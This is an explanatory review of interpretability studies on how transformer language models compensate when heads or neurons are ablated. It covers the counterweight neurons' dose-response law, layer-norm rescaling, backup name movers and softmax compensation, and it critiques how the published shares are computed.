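Even so, a few neurons accounted for most of the rise. The published values for true statements at the natural dose imply that one neuron supplied about 68% of the combined rise among the 12 opposing units in Gemma-2-9B-it, and that two supplied about four fifths in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The top two were again picked after the fact, but each value is an average over hundreds of statements, so noise can have inflated it only slightly. These averages also suggest that the same few neurons respond repeatedly within one task, unlike the changing sets that Rushing and Nanda found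 across general text.

Ahmad and colleagues counted 6,310 units in Qwen whose weights point towards words for truth or falsehood, and they report responses for only 21. The two neurons dominate those 21, but the thousands of units they did not measure could together still contribute a good deal.

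## Whether opposing neurons react to the loss or opposed the signal all along

When a researcher removes a head and a later neuron stops opposing the correct token, the neuron may have reacted to the loss, or it may have less to oppose. Gong and colleagues describe self-repair as a reaction in which components that look weak in the intact model gain causal importance once the main circuit is gone. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a later unit opposes the signal with a fixed strength in every normal run, and that deleting the signal only removes this opposition.

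An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these accounts because it measures each unit only twice, once with the signal and once without. Suppose two units each lower the correct answer's logit by 0.4 in normal runs and have no effect on it after the signal is deleted. If a researcher then halves the signal instead of deleting it, a unit that opposes the signal in fixed proportion should lower the logit by 0.2. A unit that works like a switch might still lower it by 0.4 and stop only when the signal is almost gone. The 2024 neuron rankings compared runs with and without a head, so they could not show this difference.

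### Weakening a signal by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues needed a signal they could weaken in steps, so they used a task with two opposite answers. They took 1,208 known facts and made a false version of each by substituting another answer of the same type. For example, "Honus Wagner plays baseball" might become "Honus Wagner plays football". The model reads one statement and has to answer "true" or "false".

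They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's spellings ("true", "True" and so on) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's spellings. They kept only the pairs in which a model judged both sides correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

Very few neurons account for much of this verdict. Ahmad and colleagues found one such core neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two each in Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. When they replaced the core neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement, the margin fell by 52.7% to 56.6%, depending on the model.

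These percentages overstate what the models would lose without the core, because the swap adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing the evidence for the right one. If the margin falls linearly, setting the core halfway between its two activations would reduce the margin by only about 27%.

The dose says how far along this path the experimenter has moved the core neuron:

activation = m + dose × (a − a′) / 2

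Here a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner, and m is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves it at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to 4, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2. Doses between +1 and −1 stay within the range that the pair itself produces. Ahmad and colleagues also tested −3, −5 and −7, which in this example would push the activation down to −10. (The natural and fourfold doses in their audit of the final scale are −1 and −7.)

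### Measuring a unit inside the altered run

The next step is to find out what a later unit does at each dose. For a true statement, the procedure is:

1. Run the true statement with the core at the chosen dose and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the false partner with its core at the same dose and record the later unit's activation.
3. Run the true statement again with the core still at that dose, but give the later unit the activation recorded on the partner.
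4. Subtract the new margin from the one in step 1.

The difference, E, is the unit's contribution. The unit supports the right answer at that dose if E is positive and opposes it if E is negative. The core has the same dose in both runs of the true statement, so the damage from the core itself cancels out. Unlike the direct effect that Rushing and Nanda measured, E includes the unit's effects through later components.

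At a dose of 0, the core has the same activation on both statements. If the later unit still distinguishes them, that information must come from elsewhere in the model.

### The straight-line law, worked for one neuron

Ahmad and colleagues propose that, within the natural range, the contribution follows a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

The constant, own, is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about which answer is right. The slope γ (gamma) is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight, because its contribution falls as the core's signal grows, and one with a positive slope is called a relay, because it passes the signal on. Each unit has the same slope for both kinds of statement but a separate constant for each kind.

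The most prominent counterweight in Gemma is neuron 7088 in layer 38, whose output promotes the word "wrong". It has a slope of −0.727 and constants of −0.332 for true statements and −0.103 for false ones. For a true statement in a normal run, the law gives −0.332 − 0.727 = −1.06, so the neuron should lower the margin by about one logit. At a dose of −1, the second term changes sign and the law gives +0.40. The next table compares these predictions with the measured averages.

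| Dose | True, predicted | True, measured | False, predicted | False, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.06 | −1.42 | −0.83 | −0.72 |
| −1 | +0.40 | +0.47 | +0.62 | +0.61 |
| −3 | +1.85 | +1.06 | +2.08 | +2.20 |
| −7 | +4.76 | +1.22 | +4.99 | +2.73 |

The law predicts every sign correctly, but its prediction for the normal contribution on true statements is off by a quarter. The measured values change faster on true statements than on false ones, so the single slope used for both fits neither exactly. The response levels off beyond the natural range, and at a dose of −7 the prediction for true statements is almost four times too large. The law fits a similar neuron in Mistral much better, with errors of about 0.03 at both ends of the natural range.

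The Gemma neuron should still oppose the right answer at a dose of 0, by 0.33 on true statements and 0.10 on false ones. Removing the core's signal therefore weakens the neuron's opposition but does not end it. The top repairing neurons in Pythia-160M behaved similarly.

The neuron supports the right answer only when the core points to the wrong one. With the core at −1, overriding this one neuron lowered Gemma's margin from 1.55 to 1.08 on true statements and from 2.80 to 2.19 on false ones. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that the neuron was restoring 17% of the margin that the swap had removed on true statements, and 25% on false ones.

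Those figures count only the neuron's support after the swap and leave out the opposition it removed, so they don't fully measure its compensation. They are also the strongest result among the three models examined this way. Overriding the most prominent unit in Llama reduced the surviving margin on true statements by only 1.7%. Doing the same in Qwen raised that margin from 1.12 to 1.50, because the unit was still opposing the right answer.

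### Results across four models

Ahmad and colleagues tested 97 units whose weights point towards words for truth or falsehood. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were directions within attention heads or MLP layers. Of the 81 units the core can influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero.

To test the law, the researchers fitted each line to measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the units at +½ and −½. In the table, an R-squared of 1 means the lines perfectly predicted the measurements at these new doses, and 0 means they did no better than guessing the average. The last column is the rank correlation between the size of the slope and a score calculated from the weights.

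| Model | Reachable units | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R-squared | Correlation with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.555 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.815 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.653 | 0.729 |
| All | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | | |

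The 68 units qualified because they responded to the core, and the test did not depend on how well a line fit their responses. Of the 13 that failed, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cutoff.

The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve can predict them fairly easily. Joining the two nearest measurements with a straight segment gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not single out a straight line. Calling the relationship a "law" somewhat overstates the result, because almost any smooth response looks nearly straight over a short enough range.

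To distinguish a switch from a fixed opposition, it matters more that the response is gradual than that it is linear. A unit that responded only when the signal was nearly gone should have barely moved at +½, but these units generally moved about as much as the line predicted. This is good evidence against a switch that flips at the same dose on every statement. However, each measurement is an average over hundreds of statements, so it would still change gradually if a unit switched sharply on each one but at different doses. Ruling this out would require plotting the response to individual statements.

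Many of the slopes are also very small. The largest in Llama is −0.032, so changing the core from +1 to −1 changes that unit's contribution by only about 0.06 logits, while the same change lowers Llama's margin on true statements by about two logits. With over 500 pairs, even tiny responses can be statistically reliable.

A unit counts as a counterweight if its slope is negative, even if it supports the right answer. One attention unit in Mistral has a constant of +0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it supports the right answer by about 0.22 in a normal run and by 0.30 without the core's signal. This increase looks more like a mild backup than like erasure.

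Units that oppose the right answer often do so for reasons unrelated to the core. Among the 47 units for which the share could be calculated, the core accounted for only 39% of the median unit's normal contribution, so most of the opposition would remain after an experimenter neutralised the core.

### Predicting the response from the weights

If the opposition is a permanent feature of the model, its strength should be predictable from the weights alone. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later unit reads. They scored the alignment against 2,000 random units from the same layer. Better-aligned units tended to have larger slopes in all four models, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

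The score ranks units by the size of their slopes but doesn't give their exact size or sign, so it can't be used to distinguish counterweights from relays. It also tracks a unit's contribution in a normal run about as well as it tracks the slope. This is hard to avoid because, under the law, that contribution equals the constant plus the slope.

The correlation does little to settle whether the units react to the loss or oppose the signal all along. A dormant backup that the core's output keeps switched off would also have to read that output, so its input weights would be aligned with the core too. The dose experiments are needed to show when units respond strongly, since the weights show only which ones can.

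The same prominent units responded in the base versions of the four models, so instruction tuning did not create the response. This is better evidence that the response is built into the model. In Gemma, 11 units opposed the right answer in both versions, and all 11 had switched to supporting it by the largest dose.

### The name movers in GPT-2 Small

Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for the true-or-false task themselves, then tried the method on a circuit that other researchers had already mapped, the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small. Here the two opposite prompts are the same sentence with the names exchanged, and the core is two name-mover heads in layer 9, L9H6 and L9H9. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, so the core can affect them.

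Seven of the ten heads fit the law, and all seven are counterweights. The criterion was stricter than before because it required a reliable slope and a response that was not mainly curved. L10H7, the head that suppresses copied words, has the steepest slope at −0.886, and the next steepest is −0.127.

Two backup name movers, L10H1 and L10H6, showed no measurable response. The response of the remaining head, L11H10, first fell and then rose. This head also suppresses copied names, and it depends on the core largely through L10H7. When Ahmad and colleagues added L10H7 to the core and controlled all three heads together, the response of L11H10 became nearly straight. L10H7 is a convincing explanation for the curve in this head, but this one exception shows that a unit's measured slope depends on which other components are free to respond.

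The count of seven depends somewhat on the method. With a different reference for the measurements, all ten heads pass. Without the data from normal runs, two of the reachable heads no longer pass, and one head that the core can't reach does.

Five of the seven heads are backup name movers, so Ahmad and colleagues interpret backup behaviour as the release of an existing coupling. Their slopes add up to about 0.31, so neutralising the core should raise the five heads' combined contribution by about 0.31 logits. But Gong and colleagues found that the contribution of eight backups rose by 1.11 when they zero-ablated three name movers. They removed more heads, used a harsher ablation and counted only direct contributions, so the difference doesn't refute the law, but it is unclear whether release can account for the whole rise.

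### Ordinary ablations as uncontrolled doses

Any value that an experimenter gives the core corresponds to some dose. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

dose = 2 × (v − m) / (a − a′)

where v is the new activation. The next table applies this to the invented neuron with an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and assumes an average of 4.4 over the whole dataset.

| Replacement | New activation | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
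|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Dataset average | 4.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Activation from another true statement | about 6 | about +1 | about −1 |
| Activation from another false statement | about 2 | about −1 | about +1 |

On the false statement, zero ablation doubles the signal the researcher meant to remove. Zero is neutral only if it is the neuron's midpoint, which it seldom is for neurons specialised for a task.

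Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on individual pairs. If the two activations were 4.2 and 4.0 instead of 6 and 2, the same average of 4.4 would be a dose of +3 on the true statement. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation put L9H6 outside the natural range on 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9.

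Resample ablation on a task like this is about equally likely to draw a substitute from the same kind of statement as from the opposite kind. The first leaves the signal almost unchanged, and the second reverses it. The signal after ablation therefore averages about 0, but it is close to 0 in few individual runs.

A unit with a fixed slope would therefore appear to compensate by different amounts from one run to the next. This could explain some of the scatter between tokens that Rushing and Nanda observed, though nobody has tested it on their data. Testing it would also be difficult, because defining a dose requires an input with an opposite, as a false statement has in a true one, and a token in the middle of a recipe has no opposite.

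The law also limits what zero and mean ablation can reveal. Each gives the core the same activation on both statements, so the core no longer distinguishes them. This can remove a counterweight's opposition to the core, but under the law it can't turn that opposition into support for the right answer on both statements. The sign changes in the renormalization audit depended on swapping in the opposite signal, so they should not appear in a study that only zero- or mean-ablates the core.

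### The claim of a single mechanism

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues propose one, a coupling that exists before any ablation. The coupling can't explain all self-repair, because they accept that rescaling also plays a part after an ablation. At most, it could be the single explanation for what later heads and neurons do.

Even there, the law describes how much a unit responds but not how, and several mechanisms could produce the same sloping line. L10H7 responds by attending less to a name, while an MLP neuron responds through its activation. Ahmad and colleagues also leave open whether a unit's contribution changes because its own input changed or because later components use its output differently.

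The test included only units with readable vocabulary, so it would have missed any dormant backup without it. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to units chosen this way. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't rule out units that have almost no coupling in the normal model but switch on after an ablation.

The law also breaks down at doses that many ablations reach. Only 10 of the 68 units stay on their lines beyond a dose of −1, and zero and mean ablation often go outside the natural range. So even if the law holds perfectly within that range, it may not predict how much self-repair an ordinary ablation produces.

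The work is a preprint from October 2026, and other researchers have had little time to check it. Apart from the GPT-2 test, it covers one task and one answer position. But the response doesn't depend entirely on swapping the core. Ahmad and colleagues also trained a separate perturbation to disturb the verdict throughout the model. Of the 31 units they compared, 15 came to support the right answer on both kinds of statement under the swap, the perturbation and the two combined.

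There is good evidence that many later units already respond to the core's signal in normal runs, and that weakening the signal gradually changes what they contribute. The evidence that this explains all compensation by heads and neurons is much weaker.

### Self-repair as a by-product

The disagreement is narrower than the two conclusions suggest, because neither paper describes self-repair as something models learned for its own sake. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda suggested that many apparent repairs might, like rescaling, turn out to be uninteresting by-products of pushing a model into states that training never prepared it for, though they did not claim that all of them would.

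Rushing and Nanda also offered a more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token and many layers reduce its error. If several heads can copy a name, the earliest one does so and adds a signal that the name has been copied. If that head is removed, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head can respond to it. In support, they found heads that respond to their own output. When they added three times the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium back into the stream that the head reads, its direct effect fell. The drop grew with the amount they added, but a component that had opposed the signal all along would show the same pattern. As evidence against the hypothesis, they noticed informally that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired, perhaps because they are needed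 in almost every text.

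## How much of the compensation each source explains

Only three things can respond directly to the loss of a head and change the logits: later attention heads, later MLP layers and the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda therefore split the self-repair of each head into three parts:

self-repair = H + M + N

H is the total change in the direct effects of all later heads, and M is the same total for later MLP layers. N is the remainder, which is attributed to the final normalization. All three were calculated for every head in several models, on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was highest.

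### What the remainder contains

A quantity found by subtraction usually collects everything the other terms missed. N is better defined than that, because it has an exact formula. Because Rushing and Nanda measure every direct effect with the original scale, freezing that scale would make the correct token's logit after the ablation

logit + ΔDE + H + M

where ΔDE again covers only the removed head. Letting the scale change multiplies the whole sum by the rescaling ratio g:

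logit' = g × (logit + ΔDE + H + M)

Self-repair is logit' − logit − ΔDE. Taking H and M away from that leaves

N = (g − 1) × (logit + ΔDE + H + M)

This formula again leaves out the constant b. For a last-layer head in a parallel model, H and M are zero, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12 and removing a head directly lowers it by 0.5. Neurons in the last MLP layer then reduce the logit by 0.15 less than before, while the contributions of later heads do not change. With a frozen scale, the logit would be 12 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 11.65. If g is 1.02, rescaling raises it to 11.883, an increase N of 0.233. The logit therefore falls by 0.117 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.383.

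Rescaling accounted for 61% of that self-repair but restored only 47% of the head's direct effect. The gap between these two percentages can be much larger. In the next table, the head and g are the same, but the neurons' contribution varies.

| Contribution of the neurons | Contribution of rescaling | Self-repair | Rescaling as a share of self-repair | Rescaling as a share of the direct effect |
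|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 100% | 46% |
| +0.15 | 0.233 | 0.383 | 61% | 47% |
| +0.50 | 0.240 | 0.740 | 32% | 48% |
| −0.20 | 0.226 | 0.026 | 869% | 45% |

Rescaling restores a nearly constant share of the direct effect, because it acts on the whole logit and the neurons change that logit only slightly. Its share of self-repair depends mostly on what the neurons do. In the last row, the neurons make the loss worse and rescaling almost exactly offsets them, so total self-repair is close to zero and the percentage is meaningless.

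### The 30% figure

Rushing and Nanda's best-known figure for rescaling is "around 30%", the average they found in many layers of most of the models. To calculate it, they divided N on each token by the head's original direct effect on that token, limited the resulting fractions to between 0% and 100%, and averaged them.

Rushing and Nanda's figure for layer normalization rescaling is a share of the direct effect, and they describe it that way in the abstract of their preprint. In the discussion, however, they write that rescaling explains up to around 30% of the self-repair. The abstract of the conference version gives no number, but in the introduction they attribute "possibly 30%" of the self-repairing of direct effects to the normalization.

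The share of self-repair that each source explains varies by head. For a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, rescaling accounts for all of the self-repair, but it might restore only 30% of the head's direct effect.

According to the appendix, the clipping means that the 30% average could also arise if rescaling restored more than the head's whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. If 30 tokens in 100 are cut down to 100% and the other 70 are raised to 0, the average is 30%, the same as if rescaling had restored 30% on every token. Such a split seems unlikely for L11H2 in Pythia-160M, where the scale ratio was above 1 on about 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation. The fraction should be positive on most of those tokens, so few would be raised to 0. But that head is a hand-picked example, and others may be closer to the split.

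Clipping can also make the average positive when rescaling has no effect on average. Suppose the fractions on four tokens are −300%, −100%, 100% and 300%. Their average is zero, but clipping changes them to 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 50%. A clipped average can never be negative, and it is positive if rescaling helps on even one token, so it cannot identify a head for which rescaling doesn't help overall.

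The upper limit has the opposite effect. If we treat the three earlier cases with a logit of 12 as three tokens, rescaling restores 238% of the direct effect of 0.1, 46% of the direct effect of 0.5 and 10% of the direct effect of 2.

| Way of combining the three tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the fractions | 98% |
| Average of the fractions after clipping | 52% |
| Total amount restored, divided by total direct effect | 26% |

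Here clipping lowers the average from 98% to 52%, which is still twice the result from the totals. Readers cannot tell whether clipping made the published 30% too high or too low without the underlying distribution of fractions.

Rushing and Nanda had a good reason to clip the fractions, because averaging the raw fractions over all tokens gave values too extreme to interpret. But the raw version also included tokens outside the top 2%, so comparing it with the 30% version does not show the effect of clipping alone.

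The restriction probably raises g, and with it the figure, because other components tend to agree with the head on those tokens. But it also selects large direct effects, which lowers the figure by making any given amount of rescaling a smaller fraction of the direct effect.

A figure of 30% is at least plausible. If the logit is 12 before ablation and no other component responds, restoring 30% of a direct effect of 0.5 requires a scale ratio g of only 1.013. For a direct effect of 2, g must be 1.06, the top of the range in Rushing and Nanda's plot of scale ratios for L11H2.

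Dividing totals would have avoided most of these problems, because tokens with tiny direct effects would then carry little weight. Rushing and Nanda plotted each head's average rescaling in logits and, on the same kind of selection, its average self-repair, for seven models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. They do not report the ratio of the two averages, which would give the share of each head's self-repair that rescaling explains without any clipping, though it would still be unstable for heads with very little self-repair. They recommend treating the 30% as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise measurement, which seems right. The logit plots are better evidence than the percentage that rescaling matters in later layers.

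### Why the neurons have no matching figure

Rushing and Nanda do not give a clipped average for M, though it would have been as easy to calculate as the one for N, because M covers every neuron in every later MLP layer. That average would not measure sparse anti-erasure alone, because M also includes neurons that started to promote the token and the many small changes in other neurons.

Calculating the total repair from anti-erasing neurons alone requires a rule for which neurons to count. In the earlier example of a layer whose small changes cancel, the three large neurons account for 100% of the layer's repair, but all the neurons whose contributions rose account for 250%. Counting only neurons that opposed the token beforehand doesn't resolve this, since many of the neurons with small rises would also qualify.

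Rushing and Nanda remark informally that a few top neurons often supply most of the layer's repair. That share is a fraction of the layer's repair, so it has a different denominator from the 30%. In the example with a self-repair of 0.383 logits, the last layer's neurons supply 0.15. If the top few supplied 90% of that, they would account for 0.135 logits, which is 35% of the self-repair and 27% of the direct effect. In a layer that repaired only 0.02 logits, the same 90% would be 0.018 logits.

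The rankings give a rough lower limit for one neuron. In Llama-7B, the top-ranked neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. It is by definition the neuron that rose the most, so its value is almost never negative, and its average must be at least 4% of the direct effect. This figure covers one neuron for one head, and choosing the largest value from thousands of neurons inflates it. Adding the 4% to the 30% would not give the explained share.

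### What the two sources leave over

Except for last-layer heads in parallel models, some of the repair may come from neither rescaling nor a few anti-erasing neurons.

Later attention heads are the most obvious candidate. Rushing and Nanda had to calculate H for each head to find N, but they do not publish H's share. The best figures come from the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose by 1.11 logits and that of the other surviving heads by 1.16. The known backups supplied only about half of the heads' combined rise. A little of that combined rise is rescaling.

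Freezing the same backups gives a smaller estimate of their compensation. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the eight backups at their original outputs, which eliminated the extra 1.11 logits the backups had contributed directly. The model's preference for the right name fell by only a further 0.57 logits, presumably because other components made up some of the difference. The backups' compensation is therefore 1.11 logits when measured by adding up direct contributions, and 0.57 when measured by how much the preference falls without their response.

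Even this well-studied circuit does not fully reproduce the model's response. Gong and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, removed the name movers, and compared the resulting drop in preference with the full model's drop. The two drops differed by 0.47 logits for the circuit without the backups and by 0.30 for the full documented circuit. When they instead added the eight heads their own method ranked highest to the circuit without backups, the gap was 0.24. That is nearly as large as the full model's drop of 0.28 when they zero-ablate the name movers.

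Small changes across many neurons could also add up. In Pythia-160M, 40% of the last MLP layer is about 1,230 neurons. If each shifted by only 0.0001 logits in the same direction, they would add 0.12 logits, nearly as much as the 0.15 in the worked example. A ranking of individual neurons would not show this, because each change is tiny. Rushing and Nanda suspect that most of the small changes cancel, but they note that other mechanisms in the MLP layers may work through them.

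Rescaling is less separate from the other sources than the formula implies, because the final scale depends on everything in the residual stream, including what later components write after the ablation. For example, a neuron that becomes less active writes a shorter vector, which can shorten the stream and raise g.

Suppose that removing the head in the worked example raises g to 1.02, but only to 1.015 if the neurons are frozen. Freezing the neurons then leaves a self-repair of 0.015 × 11.5, or about 0.17, instead of 0.38, so by this test the neurons are responsible for 0.21, or 55%. Freezing the scale and letting the neurons respond leaves 0.15, so rescaling is responsible for 0.23, or 61%. The two shares add up to 116% because about 0.06 logits of repair require both the neurons and the scale to change.

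Rushing and Nanda's formula assigns all of that overlap to the normalization. Their other experiment excludes that overlap because they froze every later head and MLP layer and let only the scale change. The two approaches agree exactly only for last-layer heads in parallel models.

N may understate how much of the repair comes from normalization, because it covers only the final normalization. When an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, earlier normalizations rescale the input to every later head and MLP layer, which may respond to the change. The formula counts those responses under H and M, even though a change of scale triggered them. No published figure measures this part separately.

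### Compensation inside the attention softmax

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of compensation, which happens within a single attention head. A head first computes a score for each position it can attend to. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. Because the total is fixed, lowering one weight raises the others.

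In one example, a head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the positions hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If an experimenter removes the score of the first position, its weight moves to the second, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1, so each score looks irrelevant when tested alone. Removing both sends all the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

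Gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change, miss the same scores. Edin and colleagues derive the gradient of a logit z with respect to the score a of position j:

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (cⱼ − cₖ)

Here s is a position's attention weight, and c is how fast the logit changes if that weight alone changes. When all the positions with substantial weight have the same c, the differences between their c values are zero, and only positions with very little weight contribute to the sum. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and c values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first position's score is 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045, although the logit changes at a rate of 1 if that position's weight is changed directly.

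The search for this in real models was limited to the most important 1% of attention weights, and to cases where at least two positions had a weight above 0.01 and similar values of c. Every input contained such cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and the dataset. In Llama-3.2-1B, on a fact-checking dataset, removing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

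This is convincing evidence that the mechanism operates in trained models, but much weaker evidence of how important it is. Edin and colleagues ran the comparison only on cases they had already selected for the property, and a count per input is hard to interpret without the number of cases that could have qualified. They also removed attention scores rather than heads, so they did not measure what share of head-level self-repair the mechanism explains.

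Softmax compensation would not add a fourth term to the accounting either. Removing a whole head also removes its softmax, so the mechanism could only matter in later heads. Suppose the removed head had helped a later head attend to one of two positions with the same content. After the ablation, the later head attends to the other position instead. Its output and direct effect hardly change, so it adds almost nothing to H. The softmax has prevented further damage, but the self-repair formula does not count that as repair. If the attention moves to a position that favours the correct token more strongly, the later head's direct effect rises, but H already includes that rise.

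Edin and colleagues also offer a loose comparison between softmax compensation and rescaling. Their method scores how much each input token contributed to a prediction, with a separate correction for each effect. They judged it partly by comprehensiveness, which is higher when removing the top-scored tokens damages the prediction more. For Llama-3.2-1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness was 0.69 with the full method, 0.36 without the correction that freezes the normalization scales, and 0.68 without the softmax correction. In Qwen2.5-3B, dropping either correction slightly improved the result. Normalization seems to distort the token scores more than the softmax does in several of the models, but the test covers every normalization in the network and measures how well the method ranks tokens, not how much the model compensates for a lost head.

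### The published shares side by side

Changing the denominator can reverse a comparison even within one study. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their true-or-false experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, where the most prominent opposing neuron responded somewhat less strongly than in the instruction-tuned version. At the largest dose, its contribution, summed over both kinds of statement, went from −4.91 to +7.15 in the base model and from −5.76 to +8.74 in the tuned one. Yet they report that the responding units restored 22% to 27% of the lost verdict in the base model and only 9% to 10% in the tuned one. The base model's initial verdict was about a third as strong, so a similar response makes up a larger share of it.

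In the table below, "reversal" means that the experimenters replaced the signal of the important upstream neurons with the opposite signal.

| Share | What supplied it | Source | Model | Intervention | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30% | Final normalization | Rushing and Nanda | Several models | Resample ablation of single heads, top 2% of tokens | Head's direct effect, clipped on each token |
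| At least 10%, in over 40% of cases | Top-ranked neuron of the last layer | Rushing and Nanda | Llama-7B | Resample ablation of L30H8, top 2% of tokens | Head's direct effect |
| About 70% | All later components | McGrath and colleagues | 7B Chinchilla-family model | Resample ablation of whole middle attention layers | Layer's direct effect |
| 39% | Two heads that suppress copied words | McDougall and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Ablation of the name movers | Self-repair by later components |
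| 81% | Growth that survives frozen scales | Gong and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Zero ablation of three name movers | Growth in the backup heads' effect on the output |
| 17% and 25% | One neuron | Ahmad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | Reversal of two neurons | Margin lost on true and on false statements |
| 9% to 10% | Responding units | Ahmad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reversal of two neurons | Lost verdict |
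| 22% to 27% | Responding units | Ahmad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | Reversal of two neurons | Lost verdict |
| At most 4.5% | Final normalization | Ahmad and colleagues | Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Reversal of one or two neurons, up to the fourfold dose | Change in one unit's contribution |

The 30% for normalization and the 70% for all later components are not comparable, so the 40% difference between them is not the share due to heads and neurons. The 70% is an unclipped figure from removing whole layers on factual prompts in a different model.

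The two figures from Rushing and Nanda share a denominator, an intervention and a way of selecting tokens, so they are the most comparable figures for the two sources. They still can't be added, because one is an average over many heads and the other is how often a single neuron passed a threshold after the removal of one head.

The 30% figure concerns the correct token's logit and the 4.5% figure concerns a single unit's contribution, so they do not contradict each other. The 81% figure measures growth in the backups' effect, so the remaining 19% is not rescaling's share of self-repair. The denominator of the 39% figure excludes the final normalization.

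Ahmad and colleagues report that the responding units of Gemma-2-9B-it restored 6% to 9% of the lost verdict, which is less than the 17% and 25% they report for the most prominent of those units alone. The lower figures are probably averages over several units, in which case they measure how much a typical unit restored rather than how much the units restored together.
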